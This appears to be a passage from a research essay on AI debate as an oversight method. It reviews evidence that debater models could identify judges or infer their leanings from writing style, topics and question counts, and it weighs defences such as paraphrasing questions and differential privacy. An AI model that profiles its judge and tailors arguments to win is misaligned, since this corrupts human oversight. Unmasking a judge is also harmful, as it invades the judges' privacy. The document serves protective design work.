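Most people who might judge debates for pay are closer to the quiet Reddit account than to the ICML reviewer, so a debater will rarely be able to name them from one message. That protection may not last. Raising Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its accuracy from 8% to 38% on accounts it knew only a little, and from zero to 8% on accounts it did not know. The gain on unknown accounts came entirely at the highest setting.

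Designers could use the familiarity rating to screen judges before a series of debates. They would have the debater's model rate its familiarity with each prospective judge, and prefer judges with low ratings. The check would miss a judge who writes a lot under a pseudonym, and it would exclude well-known experts, who may be the best people to judge a technical question. If designers use such experts anyway, recognizing the judge may affect more than how the debater tailors its arguments. Zhong and colleagues report that models that infer they are talking to a recognized AI researcher can treat potentially harmful requests as less suspicious.

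Short texts are also harder to attribute. In a separate set of 398 private reviews by six people, Fable 5.2 named the writer of 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, which are shorter and summarize a paper's reviews. Length probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because only two of the six people wrote meta-reviews, and a summary of other people's opinions contains less of the writer's own. Fable 5.2 also did worse on shorter stories, though the samples are small. It named the writer of 14% of 29 stories under 500 words and 43% of 30 stories over 4,000 words.

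A judge's question is shorter than almost anything in these tests. Even the Reddit comments had at least 200 words each. Michael and colleagues allowed a judge 750 characters after each round, or roughly 125 words, and a typical question needs only one sentence. The danger is that a talkative judge could write as much over a five-round debate as a reviewer does, and the same two debaters would see all of it.

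On a sample of 2,000 ICML reviews, Fable 5.2's accuracy at naming the reviewer rose from 55% to 76% when the prompt included the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84%. Fable 5.2 correctly named about nine in ten of the reviewers it could have.

A debate's judge pool would usually be far smaller than 3,672 people, so a leaked list of judges could help a debater even more, especially if the judges are researchers. The list would do much less harm if the judges had published nothing, because the debater would have no writing to match to the names.

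Judges can also avoid the most obvious giveaways, such as references to their own work. Of 1,559 published reviews that Desai and colleagues tested, 106 cited the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of these cases, compared with 17% of the rest. A rule against mentioning one's own work, employer or job would do almost no harm to a debate. Rewriting the judge's messages with an AI model also makes identification less accurate, but it doesn't reliably hide writers if the identifying model has learned a lot about them.

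### What web search and linked profiles add

A debater that can search the web does not need to have learned a judge's writing in training to identify the judge. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. They condensed each user's posts into a profile, removed names, handles and links, and had the agent search the web for the user's identity. The agent correctly identified 226 users, and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between one and four dollars.

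The same approach worked on partly redacted interviews, published by Anthropic, in which scientists talked about how they use AI. From 33 transcripts about the scientists' past research, the agent correctly identified nine people, as far as the researchers could tell from their own checks. The interviewees had said much more about their own work than a debate judge normally would.

Lermen and colleagues also matched pairs of profiles without using the web, such as one person's Reddit history from two different periods. At best, their method found 68% of the true matches with 90% of its answers correct. They warn that their test profiles were easier to match than most, partly because the Hacker News users had openly linked their accounts to their real names.

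These methods depend on a long record of posts or a detailed interview, so they would reveal little from a single question. They become a threat if a debater can search the web and has many of the judge's messages. Those messages may be useful even if the judge has never published anything. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, had a model compare an anonymous text with small groups of others, choose the one in each group most likely to be by the same author, and repeat with the chosen texts. On anonymized reviews, the method found texts by the same author among tens of thousands with accuracy well above chance. A debater with access to old transcripts could use such a method to recognize a judge from earlier debates without knowing the judge's name.

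### AI judges have a style too

An AI judge's wording can reveal which company made the judge. Desai and colleagues collected 2,542 English stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 models from 11 laboratories and asked five models which model had written each text.

| Detector | Right lab, texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Right lab, texts by eight other labs | Right exact model, all texts |
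|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The top three detectors almost always identified the laboratory behind texts from the three largest laboratories, but they rarely named the exact model, especially if it was recent. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same laboratory, probably because there was little text by recent models online for it to learn from. The best detectors were no better at recognizing texts by their own company's models. Fable 5.2 identified the laboratory for 99.3% of texts by other Claude models and for all the texts by OpenAI's and Google's models.

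Whether a debater can trust such a guess depends on which models might be judging. In this test, Fable 5.2 was right only 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic", because it also gave that answer for nearly all the texts by two recent Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. If the debater already knew that the judge came from one of the three largest laboratories, the same answer would almost certainly be right.

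If a debater's developers know only which company made the judge, they cannot question the exact model in advance. An older model from the same company might be a reasonable substitute, but its leanings could differ from the judge's.

The test texts were also much longer than a judge's question, typically about 900 words for news articles and 2,000 for stories. The shortest texts from the three largest laboratories were a group of 29 under 500 words, and Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 identified the laboratory for all of them. Accuracy on a single sentence could be far lower. An AI judge that writes out its reasoning after every round would give debaters much more text to identify it from, so designers should hide that reasoning until the debate is over.

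### Responding to a judge without identifying anyone

Most judges who write short questions and have published little will remain anonymous to a debater, but their wording can still change the debater's behavior. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. They gave each conversation to two open-weight models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, followed by the same set of questions. The questions, such as whether a symptom needs medical attention, had answers that should not depend on who was asking.

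The researchers told the models nothing about the users, but the answers still varied with the users' age, gender and ethnicity. In some subjects, the models answered more than half of the questions differently for Black and white users, or for women and men. On politically charged factual questions, they were more likely to give conservative-leaning answers to older users and liberal-leaning answers to younger users.

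These differences may be small. Kearney and colleagues counted a question whenever the difference was statistically significant, and each comparison used thousands of conversations, so even a slight shift could count. For the medical and legal questions, they also chose the ones the models were least certain about, where answers are easiest to change.

The experiment does not show whether style was responsible, because the conversations also differed in topic and in what people said about themselves, and each included the chatbot's replies. A debater would see everything the judge wrote, so it could use both style and content. But a designer choosing a remedy needs to know which of them reveals the judge's identity, since standardizing the judge's spelling would not remove a remark about her grandchildren.

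In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) isolated loaded vocabulary from other features of wording. Their POLI-SHIFT test covers ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The two questions in each pair have the same meaning but use terms associated with opposite sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They collected answers from ten models, both on a five-point scale and in short free text.

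Changing the terms made the open-weight models support the opposite side of the issue in 16.9% of pairs, and the closed models in 4.2%. Much depends on the model and on the form of the answer:

| Models | Multiple choice | Free text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

Almost all of the closed models' multiple-choice reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which changed sides in 20.9% of pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. A designer should test the model that will debate instead of assuming that closed models are safe. The free-text figure for the open-weight models is uncertain because AI models scored those answers, and the rate ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model scored them.

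The average shift is stronger evidence than the reversals. For every model and both answer formats, stances moved toward the side associated with the terms in the question. The gap between the two versions averaged 0.74 points on the five-point scale across the ten models. The gap was larger, at 1.14 points, when the questions contained a political assumption, such as that immigration strains public services, but those questions differed in more than a few words.

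A model can react in this way without forming any view of who is asking. "Illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants" describe the same people differently, and the model may just be continuing in the terms it was given. The result is similar for the judge, because the model still moves toward the position the words suggest. Asking a debater what it believes about the judge could therefore miss the effect entirely.

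Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also gave models short biographies of the user. The open-weight models' average answers differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points depending on whether the biography called the user liberal or conservative, and those of two closed models differed by 0.61 and 0.68. Race, gender, age and education had little effect, which fits with Kearney and colleagues' experiment, where demographic differences were common but small. The results also suggest that a loaded term can have an effect of roughly the same order as stating the user's politics outright, so withholding a judge's profile does limited good if the debater still sees the judge's own vocabulary.

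None of these models was debating. A debater assigned a side cannot change its stance in response to a loaded word, though it could change which arguments it stresses. A debater that chooses its side could switch, as the models did in Carro and colleagues' stance-choice experiment when they read a description of the judge. Training on verdicts might strengthen the habit of responding to the judge's wording, because a judge who writes "illegal immigrants" will often favor the side that uses the term.

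If designers write the debate question and every judge receives the same version, a loaded term in it may bias the debate but reveals nothing about the individual judge, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The term becomes evidence of the judge's leaning if the judge writes the question or repeats the term while questioning a debater.

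## What a judge chooses to ask about, and how often

Suppose the debate question is whether a city should ban the slaughter of animals without stunning. One judge asks how the ban would affect religious liberty, another asks what it would cost taxpayers to enforce, and a third asks how long an unstunned animal stays conscious. All three questions are relevant and contain no loaded terms or regional spelling, but each suggests what the judge cares about. The debaters can also count questions. If a judge asks one side four questions and the other none, both can guess which side is more likely to lose.

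### How much a topic reveals

A judge's question reveals most about the judge when neither debater has mentioned its topic. Suppose 40% of the judges who care most about religious liberty would open by asking about it, compared with 10% of the others. The question then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If one debater has just spent its whole speech on religious liberty, 80% of the first group and 70% of the others might ask about it. The ratio then falls to about 1.1, because most judges in both groups would ask the same thing.

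Even if debaters can tell what a judge cares about, they may not know which side the judge will favor. A judge who asks about religious liberty may want to protect it, or may suspect that one side is using it as an excuse.

### Guessing a party from talk about other subjects

Lee, Kim and colleagues tested whether language models could tell Republicans from Democrats using conversations about topics other than politics (*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, 2026). They used 3,511 members of the debating site Debate.org who had stated their party, and about 2,000 Reddit users who had not. The researchers inferred each Reddit user's party from which of two partisan forums their comments were well received in, and excluded both forums from the test.

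The researchers gave each model one text at a time and asked it to guess the writer's party and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. On Debate.org, a text was everything one person argued in one debate. On Reddit, it was all of a person's comments in one forum, so a single text could be much longer than a judge's question.

They scored the answers with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. For Republicans, precision is the share of the model's "Republican" answers that are right, and recall is the share of actual Republicans that the model finds:

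F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. Lee and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for the two parties, so random guessing would score about 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. When the two groups are about equal in size and the model makes similar errors on both, F1 is close to the share of correct answers.

On non-political Reddit texts, GPT-4o scored 0.61 from a single text and 0.80 when the researchers combined its guesses about each user. A majority vote among the texts on which GPT-4o was most confident was the best way to combine them. On Debate.org the score rose less, from 0.62 to 0.69, perhaps because the average user there had contributed only about six texts, compared with about 23 on Reddit.

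If GPT-4o was equally accurate for both parties, its guess from a single Reddit text had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, and its combined guess had a ratio of about 4. In a pool where 30% of the judges are Republicans, a guess of "Republican" from a single text would raise the debater's estimate that the judge is Republican to 40%, and a combined guess would raise it to 63%. A debater therefore learns little about a judge's party from one question, but much more from many.

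Some subjects were much more revealing than others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.75 on politics, 0.74 on religion, 0.70 on science and 0.69 on health. Economics was also among the more revealing subjects, while sports, music, fashion and movies revealed less. The ranking was similar for Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model. Subjects tended to be more revealing if they resembled politics in content or attracted the same users.

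These scores measure how much people reveal by what they write about a subject, not by choosing the subject. In the Debate.org texts, Republicans and Democrats used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, so the terms alone were weak evidence of party. But GPT-4o was more confident and more often right about texts that contained such terms, so it must have relied on what people said about them. Similarly, a judge who asks "What about abortion?" reveals less than one who asks whether a law would protect the unborn.

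The scores could be too high or too low as estimates for debate. They could be too high because the people in the study were more openly partisan than most, and on Debate.org they were arguing a case, which reveals more than asking a question. But both models date from 2024, and current models would probably score higher on the same texts. Claude Fable 5.2 can now identify who wrote many unsigned reviews, which is much harder than choosing between two parties.

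### Can a topic identify a person?

Desai and colleagues tested how much a paper's topic alone can reveal about who wrote it. They took 34 new papers on language technology that a detector had classified as human-written, and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who worked on each paper's problem, one early-career and one senior. They told the model that they were not asking who had written the paper.

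| What Opus 5.5 received | Papers for which it named an author |
|---|---|
| Five keywords | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 53% |
| Full text, with the question of who wrote it | 76% |

There are only 34 papers, so these percentages correspond to about 4, 18 and 26 of them. Much of the jump from 12% to 53% probably comes from the topic, because an abstract describes a specific problem that few people work on, while five keywords could describe hundreds of projects. The topic doesn't explain all of it, because the abstract also contains some of the authors' own phrasing.

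A judge who asks about animal welfare reveals about as much as a keyword, while one who asks whether a particular stunning method works reliably on sheep reveals something closer to an abstract and may be one of a handful of specialists. But identifying a judge in a debate would be harder than identifying a researcher in the test. The test accepted any of a paper's co-authors as a correct answer, and researchers publish on the topics they are known for, whereas few judges have a public record that ties them to one narrow subject.

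### Lasting type and current leaning

A judge's questions can reveal the judge's type, which stays much the same from one debate to the next, and also which side the judge is leaning toward at that point in the debate. This leaning depends partly on the judge's type and partly on how the arguments have gone so far.

| What the judge does | Evidence about type | Evidence about current leaning |
|---|---|---|
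| Asks both sides what the ban would cost taxpayers | Probably cares about public spending | Almost none |
| Asks only B, three times, for the source of a statistic | Little, except perhaps a scientific background | Probably doubts B's evidence |
| Asks only B what the ban would cost taxpayers | Probably cares about public spending | May be leaning against B on cost |

A debater that knows the judge's type can use it from the first speech, and again in a later debate if it recognizes the same judge. Knowing which side the judge currently favors helps only in the remaining rounds, and that may change.

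A debate can also benefit when a debater learns the judge's current leaning. If B learns that the judge doubts its statistic, B can produce a better source or drop the claim. Blinding that hid every sign of doubt would make it harder for debaters to address the judge's real concerns. Letting a debater learn the judge's type is harder to justify.

### Counting questions at the US Supreme Court

Most of the evidence that judges' questions reveal how they will rule comes from the US Supreme Court, where nine justices question a lawyer for each side before they vote. The petitioner, who lost in the lower court, wants the justices to reverse the decision, and the respondent wants them to uphold it.

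Before John Roberts became Chief Justice, he counted the questions in 28 cases and found that the side that was asked more questions lost 24 of the cases. *Inquiring Minds Want to Know* (Johnson, Black and colleagues, 2009) tested this on 2,086 cases from 1979 to 1995, using a statistical model that also accounted for the justices' ideology, the direction of the lower court's ruling, and outside support for each side.

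When both sides received the same number of questions, the model's predicted chance of reversal was 64%. It fell to 39% when the petitioner received 50 more questions than the respondent, and to 18% at the largest gap in the data, 94 questions. The model predicted only 66.2% of the outcomes correctly, compared with about 60% from always guessing reversal. A gap of 50 questions is two standard deviations from the average, so most cases gave a much weaker signal.

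In *Inferring the Winning Party in the Supreme Court* (2010), Epstein, Landes and Posner extended the data to 2,952 cases, ending with the 2007 term. The petitioner won about 63% of the time when both sides received equal numbers of questions, and 52% when the petitioner received 25 more questions than the respondent's average of 56. If the petitioner received 125 questions, the predicted chance of winning fell to 33%.

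Their figures also show that counting questions adds little to the base rate. Petitioners won 71% of the time when they received fewer questions than the respondent, and 53% when they received more. The two situations were about equally common, so predicting that the side with more questions would lose would have been right about 59% of the time, compared with 62% for always predicting a win for the petitioner. An observer who sees a small imbalance should therefore adjust their confidence that the petitioner will win, but usually still predict it.

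A single justice's questions are a better model for most debates, because totals for the whole court can hide disagreement among the justices. When the justices split five to four for the petitioner, each side received an average of 57.5 questions, possibly because the two camps questioned opposite sides more heavily. When all nine justices voted for the petitioner, the respondent received more questions, an average of 59.0 compared with the petitioner's 51.4.

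Transcripts name the justice asking each question only from 2004 onward, so Epstein and colleagues had less data on individual justices. They found that most justices asked more questions of the side they later voted against. When Roberts voted for the respondent, he had asked the petitioner an average of 5.5 more questions. When he voted for the petitioner, he had asked the respondent only 1.9 more. The number of questions Anthony Kennedy asked each side did not predict his vote. He was the court's swing voter, and Epstein and colleagues suggest that he saw merit in both sides more often than the other justices did.

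### What remains when the counts are equal

Requiring every judge to ask the same number of questions would remove the count as a clue to the judge's identity, but not the questions' timing, tone or content. *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (Dickinson, 2023) built a separate model for each of twelve justices, using nearly 1,400 cases from 1998 to 2015. The models used only information from the justice's questions, not the justice's ideology or the lower court's decision.

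| Information the models used | Share of votes they predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None: always guess reversal | 61% |
| Number and length of questions | 58% |
| Timing and follow-ups | 62% |
| Positive or negative tone | 62% |
| Words and phrases | 64% |
| Words and phrases, plus number and length | 66% |
| All of the above | 73% |

No single group of cues did much better than always guessing reversal, but the combination did. Adding the number and length of questions to the words and phrases raised accuracy by only about two points, so a quota that equalized the counts might leave most of the signal. For example, Kennedy asked the two sides almost exactly the same number of questions, but the full model predicted 75% of his votes, compared with 65% for always guessing reversal.

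The results ranged from 52% for Sonia Sotomayor to 87% for William Rehnquist. For Sotomayor and Roberts, the full model did worse than always guessing reversal. Dickinson attributes part of the variation to the amount of data available on each justice. If that is right, a debater facing an unfamiliar judge would do worse than these models, which had learned from hundreds of each justice's earlier votes.

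Timing is the easiest of these cues to read without knowing the judge. A justice who asked a side its first question voted for that side only about 40% of the time. Justices also asked longer runs of follow-up questions to the side they voted against, averaging 2.59 questions in a row compared with 2.25 for the side they voted for. Neither cue would be available in this form in a debate with fixed question slots, although a judge could still return to the same doubt in every round.

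Phrases are harder to interpret. Kennedy sounded hostile when he asked whether a lawyer wanted the court to write an opinion taking some extreme view, but he tended to vote for that lawyer's side. Ruth Bader Ginsburg tended to vote against the side she asked "would you clarify one thing", but for the side she asked "may I ask you to clarify", a very similar phrase. Some of these patterns may be coincidences, because Dickinson's models searched millions of phrases. The real ones would mainly help a debater that had seen the same judge's earlier questions and votes.

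### Type and leaning in the court data

Court records show that questions reveal what kind of judge is asking as well as how the judge is currently leaning, and that the two are hard to separate within one case. Epstein and colleagues found that three of the four liberal justices asked liberal petitioners significantly fewer questions than conservative petitioners. Roberts, Samuel Alito and Antonin Scalia were less likely to question conservative parties than liberal ones. If Scalia pressed a liberal petitioner hard, someone who saw only that case could not tell how much of the questioning was due to his politics and how much to the lawyer's answers.

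Over many cases, the effect of individual lawyers' answers should average out. If a judge keeps pressing whichever side defends public spending, the pattern is probably a lasting trait. A debater that can link a judge's questions across debates could therefore learn the judge's type from question counts, even though the counts from any one debate reveal only a leaning.

A judge's type can also predict the verdict much better than the questions do. In Epstein and colleagues' models, the chance that Scalia would vote to reverse a liberal ruling fell from 74% to 64% when the court as a whole asked the petitioner 25 more questions. But conservative justices were on average 27 percentage points more likely to vote to reverse a liberal ruling than a conservative one, and in cases that divided the court the difference was 52 points. This is a reason to worry more about leaks of type than leaks of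 current leaning in debates on contested moral or political questions.

Bergam, Allaway and McKeown (2022), in *Legal and Political Stance Detection of SCOTUS Language*, calculated two scores for justices' ideology from transcripts of oral arguments. They found that justices who respond more to public opinion tend to express their ideology more during argument, so some judges' ideology would be easier to infer than others'. Fang and colleagues used a language model to classify justices' partisanship from their questions and remarks, with 85% accuracy. Because there were so few justices to learn from, the model may have partly recognized individuals instead of learning how conservatives and liberals question lawyers in general.

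### A weaker result from Strasbourg

For comparison, judges at the European Court of Human Rights usually let both parties finish their speeches before asking questions, and in recent years the parties have usually had a short break before they reply. In *LaCour!*, Held and Habernal (2023) transcribed 154 of the court's hearings and tested whether a judge's question could predict a later dissent, a separate opinion disagreeing with the court's decision.

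They trained several language models on questions in English, without the judges' names. In the simpler version of the test, 123 questions came from judges who later dissented and 282 from judges who wrote no separate opinion. The best model reached an F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.41 for random guessing. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, was 0.58, slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. The test set contained only about 60 questions, so even that small advantage is uncertain.

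Held and Habernal suggest that judges in Strasbourg use less biased language than US justices. That may be true, but a dissent is also harder to predict than a vote. A judge who favors the applicant will dissent only if the majority favors the government, so even a question that perfectly revealed the judge's leaning might not show whether the judge would dissent. To compare the two courts fairly, researchers would have to predict which party each Strasbourg judge supported.

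The topics of the questions may have revealed something that the wording did not. Judges who later dissented asked almost as many questions about children as judges who wrote no opinion, even though they asked fewer than half as many questions overall. Judges may disagree more in cases about children, in which case a debater could infer from the topic that the verdict is likely to be close, but not how a particular judge will vote or which side is ahead.

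### From courtrooms to AI debates

How well the court evidence carries over depends partly on why justices question the losing side more. Epstein and colleagues offer two kinds of explanation and think both play a part. One is that justices use questions to test the case. A justice may ask again after a poor answer, or use the hearing to check a written argument that seemed weak. The other is that a justice has more or less decided already and uses questions to expose one side's weaknesses to the other justices.

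A judge who decides a debate alone has no colleagues to persuade, so only the first explanation would apply. The signal could then be weaker, and more of it would reflect the quality of the arguments. Both explanations would apply to a panel whose members can see one another's questions.

The numbers themselves do not apply to AI debates. The justices in Johnson and colleagues' data asked an average of 105 questions per case, and each additional question to the petitioner lowered the petitioner's odds of winning by only about 2%. A debate judge may ask only five questions, so one extra question is a larger share of the evidence but could easily be due to chance. The researchers also had complete transcripts, but a debater with speeches still to make has to guess from the questions asked so far.

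Judges also differ in how many questions they ask. Between 2004 and 2007, Scalia asked about 25 questions per case and Clarence Thomas almost none. A debater that doesn't know a judge's habits could mistake a talkative judge for a skeptical one. It could avoid some of that error by comparing how many questions each side receives, because that comparison doesn't depend on how much the judge talks overall.

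Designers can adopt the Strasbourg schedule to limit how debaters use these guesses. If the judge asks questions only after the main speeches, the debaters cannot tailor those speeches to the judge's interests, although they can still tailor their replies. But the judge also cannot steer the debate away from an irrelevant point early on.

Designers could hide the judge's choice of topics by putting a standard set of questions to both sides in every debate, covering matters such as cost, rights and harm to animals. These questions would reveal nothing about the individual judge. Any question the judge added would stand out more clearly as the judge's choice, so the standard set would need to cover most of what judges want to know.

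## Paraphrasing the judge's questions

A standard set of questions covers only what its designers foresee. Paraphrasing lets judges ask whatever they like. A separate AI model rewrites each question before the debaters see it, replacing the judge's vocabulary and tone with its own. Researchers have tested this kind of rewriting on peer reviews, tweets and blog posts, most of them much longer than a judge's question.

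### The rewriting loop

Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, use three roles. One rewrites a text, another guesses the writer's traits from the result, and the third scores how well the rewrite keeps the meaning. Arefin and Hammad (2026), in *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, had Claude Sonnet 4 do the rewriting and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for remaining clues, because a separate model may catch what the rewriter misses. In a debate, a similar loop would have five steps:

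1. The judge writes a question in private, and the software sends it to the paraphraser with the transcript so far. The paraphraser needs the transcript to work out what "that figure" refers to. It does not need the judge's name or profile.
2. The paraphraser rewrites the question in a house style, such as short neutral sentences with one spelling convention and no first person. It may also soften the question or add something the judge didn't ask.
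3. A checker compares the two versions. It needs specific instructions: does the rewrite ask the same debater for the same thing, with the same force? A general score for similarity can miss a change of tone.
4. An auditor that has not seen the original guesses the judge's traits from the rewrite and lists the words that gave them away. If it is worse at this than the debaters are, it will approve questions that still reveal the judge's type.
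5. The paraphraser receives the list and tries again. The loop stops when the auditor finds nothing more or after a fixed number of rounds.

Designers also need to compare the auditor's estimate with the base rate. If 30% of the judges in the pool are rule-minded, and the auditor estimates a 31% chance that this judge is, the rewrite has hidden almost everything this auditor could have detected.

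Sometimes the loop will reach its limit with clues still in the text. The designers then have to decide whether to send the question anyway, make it vaguer, or return it to the judge.

### How well rewriting hides the writer

Desai and colleagues tested a single rewrite with no checker or auditor. They asked Gemini 4 Argon to make each writer's style less identifiable while keeping the content and meaning. Argon rewrote each text twice, and then Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 tried to name the writers.

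| Texts | Writer named from the original | Writer named from the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews by six people | 41% | 15–16% |
| Public peer reviews | 21–24% | 15% |
| Public peer reviews, leaving out AI-written ones | 36–39% | 25% |
| Reddit comments | 10–17% | 7–10% |
| Stories | 19–20% | 16% |
| Research papers | 32–35% | 25–31% |

The ranges cover the two models, and the figures for rewrites are averages over both versions. Rewriting cut the success rate by more than 60% on the private reviews, but by only about 10–20% on stories and papers. A faithful paraphrase keeps a story's plot and a paper's findings, which can identify a writer whose work the model knows. Opus 5.5 rated itself very familiar with the writers of 34 of the stories. It named 32 of those writers from the originals and an average of 27.5 from the rewrites.

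Peer reviews are the closest match to a judge's questions, and their subject alone reveals little about who wrote them. When Opus 5.5 received only the title and abstract of the paper under review, it named the reviewer 2% of the time. Excluding AI-written reviews, the models still named about a quarter of the reviewers after paraphrasing. Much of the identifying information that remained was probably the reviewers' choice of what to praise, doubt or ask for, which a paraphraser has to keep.

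These figures may understate the risk for well-known judges, because the rewriting test did not include Claude Fable 5.2, the model best at naming writers. They probably overstate the risk for most judges, who write short questions and have published little.

In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on plain paraphrasing by telling the rewriter what to hide. A small language model read five samples of a person's writing, described their sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation, and then rewrote the person's texts to suppress those habits. They trained one classifier to recognize ten bloggers and another to recognize nine writers of Google reviews, and scored both by F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

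| Version | Blog posts | Google reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66 | 77 |
| Plain paraphrase | 37 | 29 |
| Rewrite in a neutral style | 24 | 23 |
| Rewrite guided by a description of the writer's style | 26 | 21 |

The guided rewrite reduced F1 by 60–70%, but asking only for a neutral style worked about as well. On the blog posts, the guided version kept somewhat more of the informative vocabulary. For debate, this suggests that rewriting every judge's questions in one house style can provide most of the protection without anyone compiling a description of each judge.

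The classifiers in the table had learned only from original texts. When Khan and colleagues retrained the Google review classifier on rewritten texts, its F1 rose from 21 to 35. *With Privacy, Size Matters* (2025) calls an attacker that learns from rewritten texts "adaptive" and one that learns only from originals "static". Debaters in training would be adaptive, since they would read thousands of rewritten questions and see how each judge ruled. Designers should therefore train the auditor on rewritten questions too.

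### Style is easier to remove than content

Arefin and Hammad ran their loop on the tweet histories of 250 people. At the start, 98.8% of the histories contained slang or other informal language, and at the end none did. References to popular culture fell from 62.0% of histories to 2.8%. But details about people's personal lives fell only from 81.6% to 48.4%, and clues to age or other demographics from 18.8% to 11.6%. Arefin and Hammad explain that people often reveal such details indirectly, so they are hard to remove without damaging the meaning.

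Removing more of the content hides more of the writer's traits, but it has a drawback. Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite short comments by fictional people, guess the writer's traits and improve its own output. They then tested whether GPT-4 could infer eight traits, including age, education, occupation and marital status. The "hard" comments in this table implied the traits through context instead of stating them.

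| | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comments: traits guessed correctly | 62.5% | 39.1% | 30.2% | 26.3% |
| Ordinary comments: meaning kept | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Hard comments: traits guessed correctly | 84.6% | 60.9% | 54.0% | 50.5% |
| Hard comments: meaning kept | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The effect varied widely between traits, which the averages don't show. After three rounds on the ordinary comments, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 65% to 8% for occupation and from 46% to 1% for location, but rose slightly for age, from 41% to 46%. Traits such as moral outlook, which matter more in a debate, were not tested. They may be harder to hide than location, as age was, because no single word reveals them.

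Kim and colleagues give the example "Debugging life like it's faulty code!", which suggests that the writer is a programmer. An ordinary paraphrasing tool changed "code" to "program", but this did not hide the occupation. Their own model rewrote the remark as a sentence about solving puzzles, which hid the occupation but lost the idea that something in the writer's life is broken.

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, try to remove only what the message doesn't need. Their method first uses a language model to identify what the writer wants to communicate. For each trait, it then lists the cues that together reveal the trait and limits how much may remain, on a five-level scale from minimal editing to complete removal. Finally, it rewrites the text, deleting or blurring the cues that the writer's purpose doesn't require.

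On one set of Reddit-style posts, this method lowered the share of traits a model could infer from 65.0% to 35.3% and scored 0.96 for preserving meaning. Plain paraphrasing lowered the share only to 61.4%. On a second set, the method preserved more meaning than an earlier adversarial loop (0.98 compared with 0.85) but let a model infer more traits (41.0% compared with 33.4%). Shen and colleagues offer no formal privacy guarantee, and the method depends on a model's reading of the writer's purpose. Those readings' overlap with human labels ranged from 0.70 to 0.78, depending on the model.

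In a debate, this approach would work well for removing asides. If a judge mentions her grandchildren while asking about enforcement costs, the paraphraser can leave out the grandchildren. But if she asks whether anyone made a promise, what she wants to know is itself a clue to who she is, so a paraphrase that preserves the purpose of her question will also preserve the clue.

### Rewriting with random noise

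Differential privacy offers something the other methods lack, a mathematical limit on what a rewrite can reveal. The rewriter makes partly random choices, so that many different originals could have produced the same output. In the strict version, for any two questions a judge might write, the probability of getting a particular rewrite can differ by a factor of at most

e^ε

where ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. The same limit applies to the rewrite's likelihood ratio for any two types of judge. With a budget of 0.26, no rewrite could have a ratio above 1.3, however clever the debater.

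Budgets for text are usually far larger, because a small one leaves almost nothing of the original. At a budget of 25, the strictest that Khan and colleagues tested, the limit on the ratio is at least 72 billion, which is no protection. The method did hide the bloggers in practice, lowering F1 from 66 to 7, but only by ruining the text. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 41 to about 8,770. At a budget of 100, perplexity was still 928 and F1 was back up to 58. In one example at that budget, a blog post on several subjects shrank to a single sentence about the blog's design.

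According to *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026), some methods add the noise to the numbers that represent the text inside a model, while others make the choice of each word more random. *DP-Fusion* (2025) reports that one of the word-choice methods consistently produced garbled text in one of its settings.

Adding noise only where it is needed does less damage. *DP-IPI* (2026) describes a method that rewrites only the phrases in hospital notes that a detector marks as indirectly identifying, and the notes remained about as useful as before. The same method could disguise a judge's employer or home town, but not the topic of the question, because a debater can't answer a question whose subject was chosen partly at random.

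### One question at three strengths

Suppose 30% of the judge pool puts animal welfare first in the debate about banning slaughter without stunning. One judge asks the side defending the ban, "I'm a vet and I've watched sheep come round after a botched stun. Bit rich to call it humane when nobody checks, isn't it?" The likelihood ratios below are invented, but they follow the pattern in the experiments.

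| Strength | What the debaters read | What the judge loses | Likelihood ratio | Debater's estimate that she puts animal welfare first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Her own words | Nothing | 4 | 63% |
| Light: change the style | "I am a vet and have seen sheep regain consciousness after a failed stun. Is stunning humane if nobody checks that it worked?" | Her sarcasm | 3.5 | 60% |
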